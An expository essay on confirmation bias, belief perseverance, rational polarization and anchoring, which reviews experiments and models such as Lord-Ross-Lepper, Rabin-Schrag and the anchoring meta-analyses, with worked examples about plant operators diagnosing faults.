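
| Weather | Days with pain | Days without pain | Share of days with pain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damp | 10 | 30 | 25% |
| Dry | 15 | 45 | 25% |

In this invented diary, pain is equally common in both kinds of weather. But the patient has had ten damp, painful days, and each seems to confirm the belief. The patient could see that these days are no evidence for it only by comparing them with the other 90. Without a written record, that comparison would require remembering dry days on which nothing happened.

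Expectations can help people as well as mislead them. Dennis Jennings, Teresa Amabile and Lee Ross found that people underestimated real correlations when they had no theory about them, but when they had a theory, they exaggerated correlations or saw ones that did not exist. An engineer reading a plant's records could miss a real effect of vibration on a sensor if they had never considered it, or see an effect that the records don't show if they were already convinced of it.

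### Opposed groups and the same studies

In 1979, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper published the best-known experiment on biased interpretation. They selected 24 Stanford undergraduates who supported capital punishment and 24 who opposed it. Each student read about two studies that the experimenters had invented, one finding that capital punishment deterred murder and the other that it did not. For each study, the students first saw only the result, then read about its methods, criticisms of it and the researchers' replies.

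The students rated the studies on scales from −8 to +8 and reported how each one had changed their attitudes to capital punishment. Supporters of capital punishment rated the study that found deterrence 3.1 points higher than the other for how well it was conducted. Opponents rated the study that found no deterrence 1.8 points higher. The experimenters called this biased assimilation.

| What the students had just read | Reported change, supporters | Reported change, opponents |
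|---|---|---|
| Result in favour of deterrence | +1.3 | +0.4 |
| Result against deterrence | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| Details of the study in favour | +0.8 | −0.9 |
| Details of the study against | +0.7 | −0.8 |

After seeing only the results, supporters and opponents of capital punishment both reported moving in the direction of each study. After reading the details, supporters reported becoming more favourable to it whichever study they had read, and opponents less favourable. Both groups seem to have found reasons in the details to dismiss the result they disliked. By the end, supporters reported a total shift of 1.5 points towards capital punishment and opponents a shift of 1.7 points against it. In 1984 Lord, Lepper and Elizabeth Preston used the same kind of materials to test a remedy.

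Biased assimilation occurs partly because people examine unwelcome evidence more closely. *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (Edwards and Smith, 1996) reports two experiments in which people spent longer on arguments that conflicted with their beliefs, tried harder to refute them and judged them to be weaker. Close scrutiny is reasonable in itself, but operators who check a gauge's calibration only when its reading conflicts with their diagnosis will miss faults in the gauges that support it.

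Scott Plous found a similar division over nuclear safety. He gave supporters and opponents of nuclear technology the same accounts of the Three Mile Island reactor accident and of a false military alert that could have led to a missile launch. Among supporters, 54% reported becoming more pro-nuclear and 7% less. Among opponents, 45% reported becoming more anti-nuclear and 7% less. An accident that stops short of catastrophe can be read either way, because one person can point to the safeguards that held and another to those that failed.

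The finding about how people rate studies is much more secure than the conclusion psychologists have often drawn from such results, that mixed evidence drives opposed groups further apart (attitude polarization). Lord and colleagues asked students to report how much their attitudes had changed, instead of measuring them before and after. Someone who has just spent half an hour defending a view may feel more committed to it even if their attitude hasn't changed. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993), in *The Attitude Polarization Phenomenon*, found substantial biased assimilation, along with polarization in reported attitude change on capital punishment. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, concluded that people do actually move from a moderate position to an extreme one after reading mixed evidence, but infrequently.

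The 1979 experiment also lacked a comparison group, since every student read one study on each side. Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, added comparison groups by updating the original materials and randomly assigning 686 people to read one of six pairs of reports. Some pairs contained two reports in favour of deterrence, some two against it, and others were mixed or included inconclusive reports.

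The online appendix to *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* gives results for 118 participants who read one report on each side, a procedure nearly identical to the original experiment. Supporters of capital punishment rated the pro-deterrence study 3.2 points higher for how well it was conducted, and opponents rated the other study 2.8 points higher. When asked how their views had changed, the two groups again reported moving in opposite directions. According to the appendix, however, no replication that measured attitudes directly before and after had found polarization.

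The comparison between the six pairs gave a different result from people's self-reports. Reading two reports in favour of deterrence instead of two against it raised belief in deterrence by about one point on a seven-point scale, equally among supporters and opponents. General attitudes to capital punishment moved less. With the corrections in the article's *Errata*, they shifted by an estimated 0.68 of a point for supporters and 0.23 for opponents, both in the direction of the evidence. The estimates for opponents' attitudes were not statistically significant. All these figures are averages, so a few people may have moved the other way.

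To test whether people polarize only over issues that matter deeply to them, Velez and Liu (2024), in *Confronting Core Issues*, asked participants to name such an issue and used the language model GPT-3 to write arguments about it. In two experiments, participants read short arguments on both sides, and their attitudes did not polarize. In a third, they read a longer, civil argument against their position, and their attitudes weakened. Attitudes polarized only in the fourth and fifth experiments, where the arguments harshly attacked participants' positions, and one of the two measures in the fifth showed no change.

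People judge unwelcome evidence more severely, but most still shift their beliefs towards it. Someone can consider a study poor and still give it some weight. Even where polarization occurs, it may not prove bias. Benoît and Dubra (2016) argue in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization* that it is consistent with an unbiased evaluation of the evidence. For diagnosis, these results suggest that contrary readings will usually weaken an operator's belief in a wrong hypothesis, though possibly by too little.

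### The weight of early evidence

Under Bayes' rule, the order of independent observations does not affect the final odds, because the product of their likelihood ratios is the same in any order. People, however, often give more weight to what they learn first, a tendency psychologists call the primacy effect.

In 1967, Cameron Peterson and Wesley DuCharme tested how people read evidence once they hold a belief, using two urns that contained different proportions of coloured chips. Participants watched a series of draws and estimated the probability that the chips came from a particular urn. Peterson and DuCharme arranged the series so that the first 30 draws favoured one urn and the next 30 favoured the other, leaving the evidence for each equal after 60 draws.

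For example, suppose that 60% of the chips in the first urn are red and 40% are blue, with the proportions reversed in the second. Each red chip multiplies the odds for the first urn by 0.6 / 0.4, or 1.5, and each blue chip divides them by 1.5. If the first 30 draws produce 18 red chips and 12 blue ones, the odds for the first urn rise to

1.5⁶ = 11.4 to 1

or 92%. If the next 30 produce 12 red chips and 18 blue ones, the odds return to 1 to 1. Peterson and DuCharme's participants should likewise have ended up undecided, but they tended to favour the urn that the first 30 draws had indicated.

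These participants had no stake in either urn. Red chips are hard to mistake for blue ones, so the participants probably saw the later draws correctly but gave them too little weight. Nickerson also reports experiments in which drawing a bead of a certain colour made people more confident in their hypothesis about a bag's contents, although that colour was just as likely if the alternative was true. Gordon Pitz and colleagues found that people sometimes counted a draw in favour of a hypothesis when it should have counted against it.

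Primacy also affects judgments of other people. In a 1968 experiment by Edward Jones and colleagues, participants watched someone solve a series of problems. They judged the person more competent if most of the successes came early than if most came late. The right judgment is less clear here than with the urns, because a person's ability can change during a test. A fault in a plant may also develop between readings, so the latest reading often deserves more weight than the first. Relying on early readings is then a more serious error than with the urns.

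### What happens when misreading is repeated

The economists Rabin and Schrag built a mathematical model of what happens when someone misreads evidence over a long series of signals. The person in the model at first considers two hypotheses, A and B, equally likely. Each signal independently points to the true hypothesis with probability θ. The person reads signals correctly, except that when they favour one hypothesis, they misread each signal against it as support with probability q. They don't know they are doing this, and they apply Bayes' rule correctly to the signals they think they have received.

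Let A be a failed pump and B a faulty sensor. Suppose that each reading is 70% accurate, so θ = 0.7, and that q = 0.3. The sensor is actually at fault, but the operator currently favours the pump. Of all the readings, 30% wrongly point to the pump, and the operator accepts them. The other 70% point to the sensor, and the operator misreads three in ten of those. The probability that the operator perceives support for the pump is therefore

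0.30 + (0.3 × 0.70) = 0.51

An unbiased operator would see about 30 of every 100 readings pointing to the pump and 70 to the sensor. While the biased operator favours the pump, they see 51 pointing to the pump and 49 to the sensor, so the readings that should correct the error appear to support it slightly.

If the pump really had failed, the operator would perceive support for it with probability

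0.70 + (0.3 × 0.30) = 0.79

The true likelihood ratio of a perceived supporting reading is therefore 0.79 / 0.51, or 1.55. The operator is unaware of the misreading and uses 0.70 / 0.30, or 2.33. Two such readings should multiply the odds by 2.4, but the operator multiplies them by 5.4. The operator gives the correct weight to readings perceived as contrary, because those are always genuine.

The error can last a long time. Suppose the first reading wrongly pointed to the pump, making the operator 70% sure of it. Over the next ten readings, an unbiased operator would have only a 4% chance of never dropping back to 50%, compared with 26% for the biased operator.

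Some people in the model never recover. Rabin and Schrag prove that a person can become permanently certain of the wrong hypothesis, even with an unlimited number of signals, if

q > 1 − 1 / (2θ)

With θ = 0.7, the threshold is 0.286, so q = 0.3 is barely above it. At that value, the formula gives someone who starts out neutral about a 2% chance of ending up certain of the wrong hypothesis, compared with 19% at q = 0.5. More evidence therefore may not correct the error. At q = 0.3 it usually will eventually, but an operator in an emergency may not have time to wait.

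The order of the readings also matters in the model. Suppose an operator perceives three readings for the pump and two for the sensor. The operator will be 70% sure of the pump in whatever order they came. A well-informed observer who knew about the operator's bias would disagree:

| Order in which the operator perceived the readings | Operator's probability of pump failure | Probability after allowing for the bias |
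|---|---|---|
| Pump, pump, pump, sensor, sensor | 70% | 51% |
| Sensor, sensor, pump, pump, pump | 70% | 78% |

In the first case, the operator favoured the pump from the start and may have misread the second or third reading. In the second case, the operator first favoured the sensor and changed their mind despite the bias, so the evidence for the pump is probably stronger than they realise. People who have recently changed their minds can therefore be underconfident. On average, though, people in the model are overconfident, because most of them have held their current belief for most of the time they were receiving evidence.

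Rabin and Schrag prove that even an overconfident person's favoured hypothesis is more likely than not to be correct, averaged over all the evidence the person might have received. There are exceptions when the evidence is mixed. If signals are only 60% accurate and q is 0.5, there is a 27% chance that after 50 signals the person will favour a hypothesis that a well-informed observer would consider probably false.

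When feedback is weak, so that each signal is only slightly better than chance, someone who begins with a wrong belief will almost never abandon it, however small q is. Studies of professional judgment are consistent with this result. Nickerson reports that weather forecasters' stated probabilities match the outcomes fairly well, which researchers attribute to constant and immediate feedback. Many other professionals, including physicians and engineers, have been overconfident. These studies do not test the model directly, since overconfidence has other causes and the choice of questions in some experiments exaggerates it.

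The model is also much simpler than a real diagnosis. It holds q constant, although Rabin and Schrag think it reasonable to expect q to rise as a person grows more confident. People in the model never reinterpret earlier signals. The signals are independent, whereas several gauges in a plant may share a power supply and fail together. Rabin and Schrag expect broadly the same results if people overlook contrary signals instead of misreading them.

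The value of 0.3 for q is only an illustration, but some experiments have looked for the pattern in people's choices. Agnew, Bateman and colleagues combined a model of learning with an experiment to study how people choose financial advisers. They found that clients' confirmation bias reinforced their first impressions and changed what they were willing to pay for advice. Almost two-thirds of participants made choices consistent with a model in which people with limited memory use unclear signals to confirm what they currently believe. Their study is closer to Rabin and Schrag's model than the capital punishment experiments are, because it follows beliefs as they develop.

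### When the original evidence turns out to be false

Belief perseverance occurs when a belief persists after the evidence for it has been outweighed or withdrawn. Withdrawal is the clearer test because a new belief should return to where it started if all the evidence for it turns out to be fictitious. When the evidence is only outweighed, people can disagree about how far the belief should move.

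*Perseverance in self-perception and social perception* (Ross, Lepper and Hubbard, 1975) reports two experiments, with 60 female high school students and 144 female undergraduates. Participants tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones. The experimenters told some of them that they were doing very well and others that they were doing badly, regardless of their answers, and afterwards explained that the scores had been decided in advance. Participants who had received high scores still rated their own ability more highly than those who had received low ones. People who had only watched someone else do the task and heard the explanation made the same error about that person.

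*Perseverance of Social Theories* (Anderson, Lepper and Ross, 1980) reports that the participants had understood and accepted the explanation. Anderson and colleagues suspected that the belief survived because people had thought of reasons for it. Someone who believes they are good at recognising suicide notes may put this down to being sensitive to others' feelings. That reason does not depend on the scores, so it can seem just as convincing after the scores turn out to be false.

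To test this, they gave Stanford undergraduates descriptions of two firefighters, one successful and one unsuccessful. The successful firefighter preferred risky choices in one version and cautious choices in the other. The students explained in writing the relationship they found. The experimenters then told two-thirds of them that the information was fictitious and that other students had received the opposite version. Finally, all the students estimated what percentage of a successful firefighter's choices would be risky, and what percentage of an unsuccessful one's. The table shows the first percentage minus the second.

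| Version the students read | Not told it was fictitious | Told it was fictitious |
|---|---|---|
| Successful firefighter takes risks | +51.8 | +36.0 |
| Successful firefighter is cautious | −14.2 | −1.3 |
| Gap between the groups | 66.0 | 37.3 |

More than half of the gap remained, even though it had come from only two cases and the students had no personal interest in the answer. A control group that received no information about the firefighters' success averaged +25.5, so students already tended to associate success with risk-taking. The version with the cautious firefighter contradicted that expectation, yet it had the larger lasting effect.

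All the students in this first experiment wrote an explanation, so Anderson and colleagues ran a second one in which only some did. Together, the results suggested that explaining a relationship helps the belief in it to survive. Diagnosis also involves explaining. An operator who sees a false low-flow reading may conclude that debris has probably blocked the pump's inlet. If a technician later finds that the sensor was faulty, the blocked inlet may still seem plausible, although no evidence now supports it.

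Telling people more about how they were misled can reduce belief perseverance. Ross and colleagues found that an explanation describing belief perseverance itself worked better than the standard one. Greenspan and Loftus (2021), in *What happens after debriefing?*, found something similar for false details in memory. Participants watched a video of a theft, then answered questions containing errors, such as a reference to a woman's grey jacket as red. About a week after an ordinary explanation of the deception, some still endorsed the false details. In a second study with 439 people, an explanation that described the specific false details eliminated the misinformation effect. A false detail about a jacket is simpler than a causal belief, so the same correction might not work as well on a mistaken diagnosis.

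## Why people favour the hypothesis in hand, and when that is an error

An operator who keeps blaming the pump may want the pump to be at fault, or may never have considered that the sensor could be faulty. An observer would see the same behaviour in both cases, but they probably need different remedies. Nickerson reviews several explanations of confirmation bias without settling on one. He thinks it likely that motives and the limits of human thinking both contribute, and that each can work through the other.

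### The wish to believe

People find it easier to believe things they would like to be true, but that alone doesn't prove that the wish causes the belief, because desirable things may also be likely. In 1980 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Lee Ross argued that other researchers on bias had been too quick to see self-serving motives in experimental results that had other, equally plausible explanations. Nickerson points out that this was in effect accusing those researchers of confirmation bias.

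In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) argued that motives affect beliefs through ordinary thinking. People who want to reach a particular conclusion try to build a case that would persuade a neutral observer, so they search their memory for supporting facts. A student who wants to believe they will do well at university may recall past successes more readily than failures, without noticing that the search was one-sided. If the search doesn't produce a persuasive case, the student has to accept the unwelcome conclusion.

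In experiments, people were more likely to apply a statistical rule, such as the law of large numbers, when it led to the conclusion they wanted. When given a reason to want a particular trait, people also listed more memories that fitted it and produced those memories faster. They might have listed flattering memories just to make a good impression, but that would not easily explain the difference in speed. Kunda considers the case for biased memory search suggestive but "by no means ironclad".

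Her evidence that motives matter at all is stronger. People who freely agree to argue for a position they oppose often shift their attitudes towards it afterwards. In a 1978 experiment by Joel Cooper and colleagues, this shift did not occur when a tranquilliser suppressed participants' physical arousal. If the shift came only from what people already expected or believed, the tranquilliser should have made no difference.

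A motive may only determine which question people ask. An operator who hopes the pump is sound asks "is the pump all right?" and looks for signs that it is. In one experiment, people asked whether they were extraverted recalled more extraverted behaviour, and judged themselves more extraverted, than people asked whether they were introverted. If motives work only in this way, people test a conclusion they hope for in the same way as one they expect, and the two will be hard to tell apart in experiments. Kunda leaves open whether motives also make people search harder, for example by leading those who find no fault with a study's method to ask whether the researcher is incompetent.

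### Explanations that need no motive

Jonathan Evans argued that people confirm their hypotheses because they cannot think of a way to falsify them. On his account, people attend to what is present or stated and have difficulty with anything negative. They take longer to understand that something is absent than that it is present, and they make more mistakes when reasoning from negative premises. In some versions of the 2-4-6 task, experimenters told participants that it was important to look for disconfirming evidence. This sometimes changed their behaviour, but more often their performance did not improve, as one would expect if they were willing to run a falsifying test but could not think of one.

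Nickerson doubts that this difficulty can explain every form of the bias. It explains how people choose tests better than how they interpret results. For example, the students who disliked a study of capital punishment had no trouble thinking of negative things to say about it.

Derek Koehler suggested that people evaluate a hypothesis by temporarily assuming it is true, and that this assumption then affects how they see the problem, how they interpret evidence and how long they search. In an experiment by Bryan Gibson and colleagues, people who estimated one basketball team's chance of winning the NBA championship rated that chance higher, and were more willing to bet on the team, than people who had not focused on a single team. Stephen Hoch asked people for reasons to expect an event and reasons not to. People who started with the reasons to expect it thought the event more probable than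 people who started with the reasons against, although both groups had considered both sides.

David Perkins and colleagues proposed that people think about a situation only until it makes sense. Stopping early is also more comfortable, because further thought might turn up contrary evidence. Their participants rarely volunteered reasons against their own view but could give them when asked. Perkins and two other colleagues concluded that people lacked motivation rather than ability. This differs from the motive Kunda described, since a person can be unwilling to make the effort without caring which answer turns out to be right.

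Nickerson thinks people often stop searching at the first plausible explanation, though they search longer when accuracy is critical. It is hard to say when stopping early is irrational, because nobody can consider every possibility and there is no agreed rule for how much searching is enough. Stopping early is not in itself confirmation bias, but if people then collect evidence selectively, an unchecked guess can seem well tested.

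People may also have learned to argue for one side. Jonathan Baron found that many people rated one-sided arguments better than two-sided ones. Nickerson suggests that schools may encourage this by asking students to justify their opinions without asking for reasons against them.

Sometimes the available evidence is itself one-sided, so even an unbiased reader could be misled. A college that admits only applicants with high grades never sees how the others would have done, so its records cannot refute its belief that only students with high grades succeed. A plant that replaces every suspect pump without inspecting the old one never learns how many of those pumps were sound.

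### Avoiding the costlier mistake

All these explanations assume that people are trying to find out whether a hypothesis is true. James Friedrich argued in 1993 that human reasoning serves survival before truth, so people mainly try to avoid serious errors. Someone who suspects that a mushroom is poisonous will sensibly leave it alone instead of testing the suspicion.

Suppose an alarm indicates a leak of flammable solvent. Shutting the line down for a false alarm costs £20,000, and missing a real leak costs £980,000. If p is the probability of a leak, the operator should shut down when

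p × 980,000 > (1 − p) × 20,000

which is true whenever p is above 2%. If only five in every 100 alarms are real, shutting down every time wastes £1.9 million per 100 alarms, while ignoring them all costs £4.9 million. The operator should therefore treat each alarm as a leak, even though 95% of them are not.

This justifies the shutdown but not a belief that there is a leak. An operator who believed every alarm would be wrong 95 times in 100, and might never find out why the detector kept giving false alarms.

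Friedrich's account also explains a preference for the hypothesis in hand only when acting on it is the safer choice. If the operator first thinks the detector is faulty, the wish to avoid a disaster should make them look for a leak. The other explanations predict they will look for signs of a faulty detector. Cases like this could help show which explanation is right.

More generally, each explanation implies a different way to weaken the bias:

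| Explanation | Change that should weaken the bias |
|---|---|
| Wish to believe | Remove the person's stake in the answer |
| Difficulty with negative information | State the alternative in positive terms |
| Temporarily assuming the hypothesis is true | Have the person consider the rival first |
| Stopping when an account makes sense | Give more time, or a reason to be careful |
| Avoiding the costlier mistake | Change which mistake costs more |

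Several of these changes have had some effect, though Wason's number puzzle showed that removing the stake is not enough. People did much better when both rules had positive labels, DAX and MED, as Evans would expect. Kunda cites experiments in which people relied less on first impressions when they expected to justify their judgments, and more when they were under time pressure. In some of these, having to justify a judgment helped only if people knew about it before they saw the evidence. These results are easier to explain if confirmation bias has several causes.

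### When persistence is useful

Bias can be useful even when it doesn't lead directly to the truth. Johannes Kepler worked for years to show that the five regular solids determined the spacing of the planets. The idea was wrong, but his commitment to it kept him calculating until he found the three laws of planetary motion. Nickerson observes that the search for support has often kept scientists working on hard problems, sometimes with lasting results they had not expected, but he doesn't recommend the bias as a guide to truth.

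Scientists also have good reason not to abandon an established theory at the first contrary result, because new claims are often wrong. The physicist John Ziman estimated that 90% of what primary physics research journals publish is false. When astronomers observed radio sources that seemed to move apart at more than nine times the speed of light, physicists did not give up the light-speed limit. In the 1960s, scientists too ready to believe in "polywater", a supposed new form of water, began hundreds of research projects on it.

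The rejection of continental drift is harder to judge. Most geologists dismissed Alfred Wegener's theory, which identified no force strong enough to move continents. Miriam Solomon argued that their bias advanced the debate by spreading effort across rival theories. But she did not claim that only bias could have done so, and Nickerson notes that geology might have progressed faster without it.

*Under What Conditions Does Theory Obstruct Research Progress?* (Greenwald, Leippe and colleagues, 1986) describes a case in which persistence delayed a discovery. The "sleeper effect" is a delayed increase in the persuasiveness of a message that people at first discounted because they distrusted it. Researchers reported it from studies of US Army films in the 1940s, and it became standard in textbooks. In 1971 Thomas Cook pointed out that the best-known laboratory studies had shown such messages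 losing influence more slowly than others, not gaining it. Greenwald and a colleague then failed to produce a real increase in seven tests.

In 1978 Cook's group produced the effect reliably. They had waited until participants had read the message before telling them not to trust it, and Greenwald's group eventually found that this timing was critical. Greenwald and colleagues concluded that both groups should have asked under what conditions the effect occurs. Instead, both had asked whether it existed and treated the answer as a verdict on one theory. Greenwald's group had, if anything, leaned towards refuting the effect, so a determination to falsify did not protect them from fixing on a single hypothesis.

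Nickerson similarly defends some persistence in everyday beliefs. Most beliefs that matter to people have evidence on both sides, so a single contrary fact shouldn't overturn them. People also forget many of the good reasons they once had for a belief, so they would change their minds too often if they kept only the beliefs they could defend on the spot. An experienced operator may rightly distrust a gauge without remembering every time it gave a false reading.

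These arguments justify giving an old belief some weight, but not refusing to consider the evidence against it. They also don't justify people's continued belief that they are good at spotting suicide notes after they learn that their scores were invented. Nickerson accepts that reasonable caution is hard to distinguish from closed-mindedness.

### Moving apart on the same evidence

Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014) show in *Belief polarization is not always irrational* that two people can see the same evidence and become surer of opposite conclusions without either of them reasoning badly. In their simplest example, Alice and Bob glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones and see that white is winning. Alice thinks Smith is playing white and concludes that Smith is the better player, while Bob thinks Smith is playing black and concludes the opposite.

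The argument depends on a third factor, here each player's colour. Suppose only the hypothesis affects the evidence, and both people agree on how probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true and if it is false. They then have the same likelihood ratio, and Bayes' rule moves them in the same direction. They can move in opposite directions only if they disagree about a third factor that affects the evidence by a route other than the hypothesis. Two operators who disagree about whether a valve is open could reasonably draw opposite conclusions from the same pressure reading.

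Jern and colleagues tested the idea with an invented medical problem. A patient has one of four diseases. L1 and L2 belong to one class, Y1 and Y2 to another, and the treatment depends only on the class. A test names the right disease 70% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. The doctor runs it twice, and the results are L1 and Y1. If the patient has L1, the probability of these two results is 0.7 × 0.1, or 0.07. If the patient has L2, it is 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01. For a doctor who starts out favouring class Y, the calculation is:

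| Disease | Probability before | Probability of both results | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 5% | 0.07 | 9% |
| L2 | 30% | 0.01 | 8% |
| Y2 | 25% | 0.01 | 7% |
| Y1 | 40% | 0.07 | 76% |

The doctor's confidence in class Y rises from 65% to 82% even though the results conflict. The doctor already thought Y1 much more likely than L1, so the L1 result is probably the mistaken one. A second doctor with the opposite starting probabilities goes from 65% to 82% for class L, and both have applied Bayes' rule correctly.

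The doctor in the table uses a belief to discount a result and ends up holding that belief more strongly. The starting probabilities enter the calculation only once, so the doctor is not counting the same opinion twice. Throwing out the L1 result altogether would be an error, and would raise the doctor's confidence in class Y to 90%.

The capital punishment experiment might have a similar explanation. Suppose Alice is 80% sure that the death penalty deters murder and equally sure that most experts disagree with her. She also believes that studies usually reach the right answer when the experts are right, but are equally likely to go either way when the experts are wrong. Seeing one study on each side therefore suggests to her that the experts are wrong and, since she thinks they disagree with her, that she is right. Her confidence rises to 88%. An opponent who thinks the experts favour deterrence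 moves just as far the other way. Jern and colleagues claim only that the original results are consistent with this reasoning, not that the students used it. The explanation would fail for any student who realised that the experimenters had deliberately chosen one study on each side, because the mixture would then not be evidence about the experts.

Jern and colleagues gave the medical problem to 417 people online, whose answers only partly followed Bayes' rule. Among participants who had to say which of the two results was more likely to be accurate, 43% became more certain when they should have, compared with 22% in a control group whose results should not have changed their minds. Those who did not have to choose most often became less certain, although Bayes' rule called for more certainty.

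Gelpí, León-Villagrá and colleagues (2025), in *Resource-rational belief revision can mitigate as well as amplify polarization*, repeated the experiment with 314 people. Again, more participants became surer when they should have than in the control group (45% against 31%), but their average certainty rose no more than the control group's. People therefore polarized less than ideal reasoners would. In the model that best fitted their answers, a person could keep only two possibilities in mind at a time. Limited thinking, which is usually blamed for polarization, seems to have reduced it here.

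In a second study, with 1,206 people, Gelpí and colleagues gave some participants a reason to prefer one answer by making the other mean a hypothetical 5% rise in their taxes. This did not detectably change how they revised their beliefs after seeing the test results. The finding suggests that motives don't strongly affect how people interpret new evidence, although a hypothetical tax rise is a weak motive compared with a threat to someone's career or political identity.

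The philosopher Kevin Dorst raises a different objection in *Rational Polarization*. Under standard Bayesian assumptions, a person's present opinion must equal the average of the opinions they expect to hold after seeing the evidence. A doctor who is 65% sure of class Y may rise to 82% after one pair of results, but must expect other pairs to lower the figure. If the doctor could foresee that testing would make them surer, they should be surer already. Jern and colleagues therefore show that particular evidence can reasonably move people's opinions further apart, but not that people can reasonably expect to move further towards the view they already favour. Dorst thinks such predictable polarization can be rational, but he has to give up the standard assumptions to defend it.

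Some ways of updating a belief are irrational whatever else a person believes. Jern and colleagues give the example of a gambler who grows more confident that a roulette wheel favours red whether the ball lands on red, black or green. An operator who takes a normal motor current as a sign of pump failure, and would have taken an abnormal one the same way, makes the same mistake. The operator can catch it by asking, before checking the current, which result would count against pump failure.

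### One tendency or several

If confirmation bias is a single tendency, people who show it strongly in one task should also show it in others. Two studies from 2024 that shared two researchers reached different conclusions. *A common factor underlying individual differences in confirmation bias* (Berthet, Teovanović and de Gardelle, 2024) found that a common factor linked the bias across different kinds of experiment, "at least to some extent". In the preprint, *A common factor underlying confirmation bias in hypothesis testing tasks*, 200 people completed nine tasks adapted from Wason's two puzzles and from the experiments in which people choose questions to ask a stranger.

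Teovanović and Berthet (2024), in *On a generality of confirmation bias*, compared biases in searching for information, weighing evidence and remembering it. These biases were only moderately correlated, too weakly to indicate a reliable general factor. They concluded that confirmation bias is better understood as having several facets.

The findings are compatible if people have fairly consistent habits when they test hypotheses, and if those habits reveal little about how they will weigh or remember the results. A common factor across such tasks may also partly reflect the positive-test strategy, which all three original experiments encourage. Outside these puzzles, *Social information creates self-fulfilling prophecies in judgments of pain* reports that people learned more from experiences that matched what a cue had led them to expect. The size of this bias was moderately stable between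 a pain task and a mental-effort task.

The evidence so far suggests that confirmation bias is a group of related tendencies rather than a single trait. A remedy that improves how people choose tests may therefore not change how they interpret the results.

Nickerson argues that confirmation bias, in its many forms, is pervasive and strong. At the end of his survey, he admits that a thoughtful reader may suspect him of having collected evidence for his own thesis. He says he can hardly rule this out, because that would mean denying the general rule he is claiming.

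## How strong anchoring is and where it fails to appear

Besides identifying causes, operators and doctors have to estimate quantities, such as how much water has leaked from a tank or how likely a patient is to have a blood clot. Anchoring can distort these estimates. Psychologists have measured it in many hundreds of experiments, and the average effect is large, but it varies greatly with the kind of number people see and what they are asked to do with it.

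### The standard procedure

In Tversky and Kahneman's 1974 demonstration, participants watched a wheel of fortune marked from 0 to 100. *What Stimuli Are Necessary for Anchoring Effects to Occur?* reports that the wheel stopped at either 10 or 65. Participants first said whether African countries made up more or less than that percentage of the United Nations, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% for those who saw 10 and 45% for those who saw 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

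Most later experiments use the same two steps, a comparison followed by an estimate. To choose the anchors, researchers often ask a separate calibration group to estimate the quantity without an anchor. According to *Anchoring effect*, a description of the method, they typically set the anchors one standard deviation above and below that group's average. For example, participants might say whether the average winter temperature in Antarctica is higher or lower than −17°C before estimating it.

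The anchoring index expresses the result as a share of the distance between the anchors:

anchoring index = (estimate after high anchor − estimate after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

For the wheel of fortune, this is

(45 − 25) / (65 − 10) = 20 / 55 = 0.36

The index is 0 if the anchors made no difference and 1 if the estimates were as far apart as the anchors, as they would be if everyone repeated the number they had seen.

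*Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, by Jacowitz and Kahneman, set its anchors at the 15th and 85th percentiles of the calibration group's estimates. It converted each anchored estimate into a percentile of that group, so that questions about miles, people and births could be combined on one scale. *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* gives an example from their experiment. People who first compared the length of the Mississippi with 70 miles gave a median estimate of 300 miles, and people who compared it with 2,000 miles gave 1,500. The anchoring index is the difference between the medians divided by the difference between the anchors, which is 1,200 / 1,930, or 0.62.

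The Mississippi is more than 2,300 miles long, and people who saw no anchor gave a median estimate of 800 miles, so the high anchor improved people's answers. The index measures how far anchors move estimates, not how wrong the estimates are.

### The average effect

The largest summary of this research is *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis (a statistical combination of earlier studies) by Schley and Weingarten in *Management Science*. It covers 2,601 effect sizes, of which 1,280 compare a high anchor with a low one, and the average effect is a Hedges' g of 0.825.

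Hedges' g is the difference between two groups' average estimates, divided by the standard deviation of the estimates within the groups, with a slight correction for small samples. Suppose two groups of operators estimate the size of a leak, and the standard deviation within each group is 200 litres. With a g of 0.825, those who first considered a high number would estimate 165 litres more, on average, than those who first considered a low one. If the estimates follow a bell curve, the average person in the high-anchor group would give a higher estimate than about 80% of the low-anchor group.

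Schley and Weingarten report an average effect of 0.825, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.765 to 0.884. The interval describes the uncertainty in the average, not the range of effects in most experiments. They attribute about 94% of the variation in results to real differences between studies rather than chance, so a particular kind of anchor may have a much larger effect than the average or none at all.

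Journals are also more likely to publish experiments that find an anchoring effect, which inflates the average. Schley and Weingarten found extensive publication bias, but the effect was still large after they corrected for it. An earlier version of their work, *50 Years of Anchoring*, describes the resulting reduction in the effect as small.

Large replications avoid this problem because researchers commit to reporting the results whatever they are. *Investigating Variation in Replicability* describes the first Many Labs project, which repeated 13 psychological experiments with 6,344 people in 36 samples. Ten of the effects replicated consistently, including anchoring. The anchoring questions came from Jacowitz and Kahneman, except that the researchers told participants that the true value was above the low anchor or below the high one, instead of asking them to compare it with the anchor.

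| Quantity | Low anchor | High anchor | Average estimate after low anchor | Average estimate after high anchor | Anchoring index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Babies born per day in the US | 100 | 50,000 | 3,200 | 26,700 | 0.47 |
| Population of Chicago | 200,000 | 5 million | 1.03 million | 3.00 million | 0.41 |
| Height of Mount Everest (feet) | 2,000 | 45,500 | 11,800 | 34,500 | 0.52 |
| San Francisco to New York (miles) | 1,500 | 6,000 | 2,850 | 3,990 | 0.25 |

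The distance between the two cities had the lowest index, perhaps because many participants already had a rough idea of it.

These results also show why the anchoring index and standardised measures such as g can disagree. Anchoring was stronger in the project than in the original experiment by the standardised measure, but the estimates moved less. In the original, estimates of daily births were 1,000 with the low anchor and 40,000 with the high anchor, giving an index of 0.78. A standardised effect is larger when people's estimates are less spread out, even if the anchor moves them no further. The two studies also calculated their effects differently, which may explain part of the discrepancy.

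### What makes the effect larger or smaller

Comparing old experiments is a weak way to find out what strengthens or weakens anchoring. Experiments with payment for accuracy, for example, may also have different questions or participants. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* therefore reports a new experiment with 1,968 people, in which the researchers varied many features of the task. They preregistered the experiment, recording their plans before collecting data.

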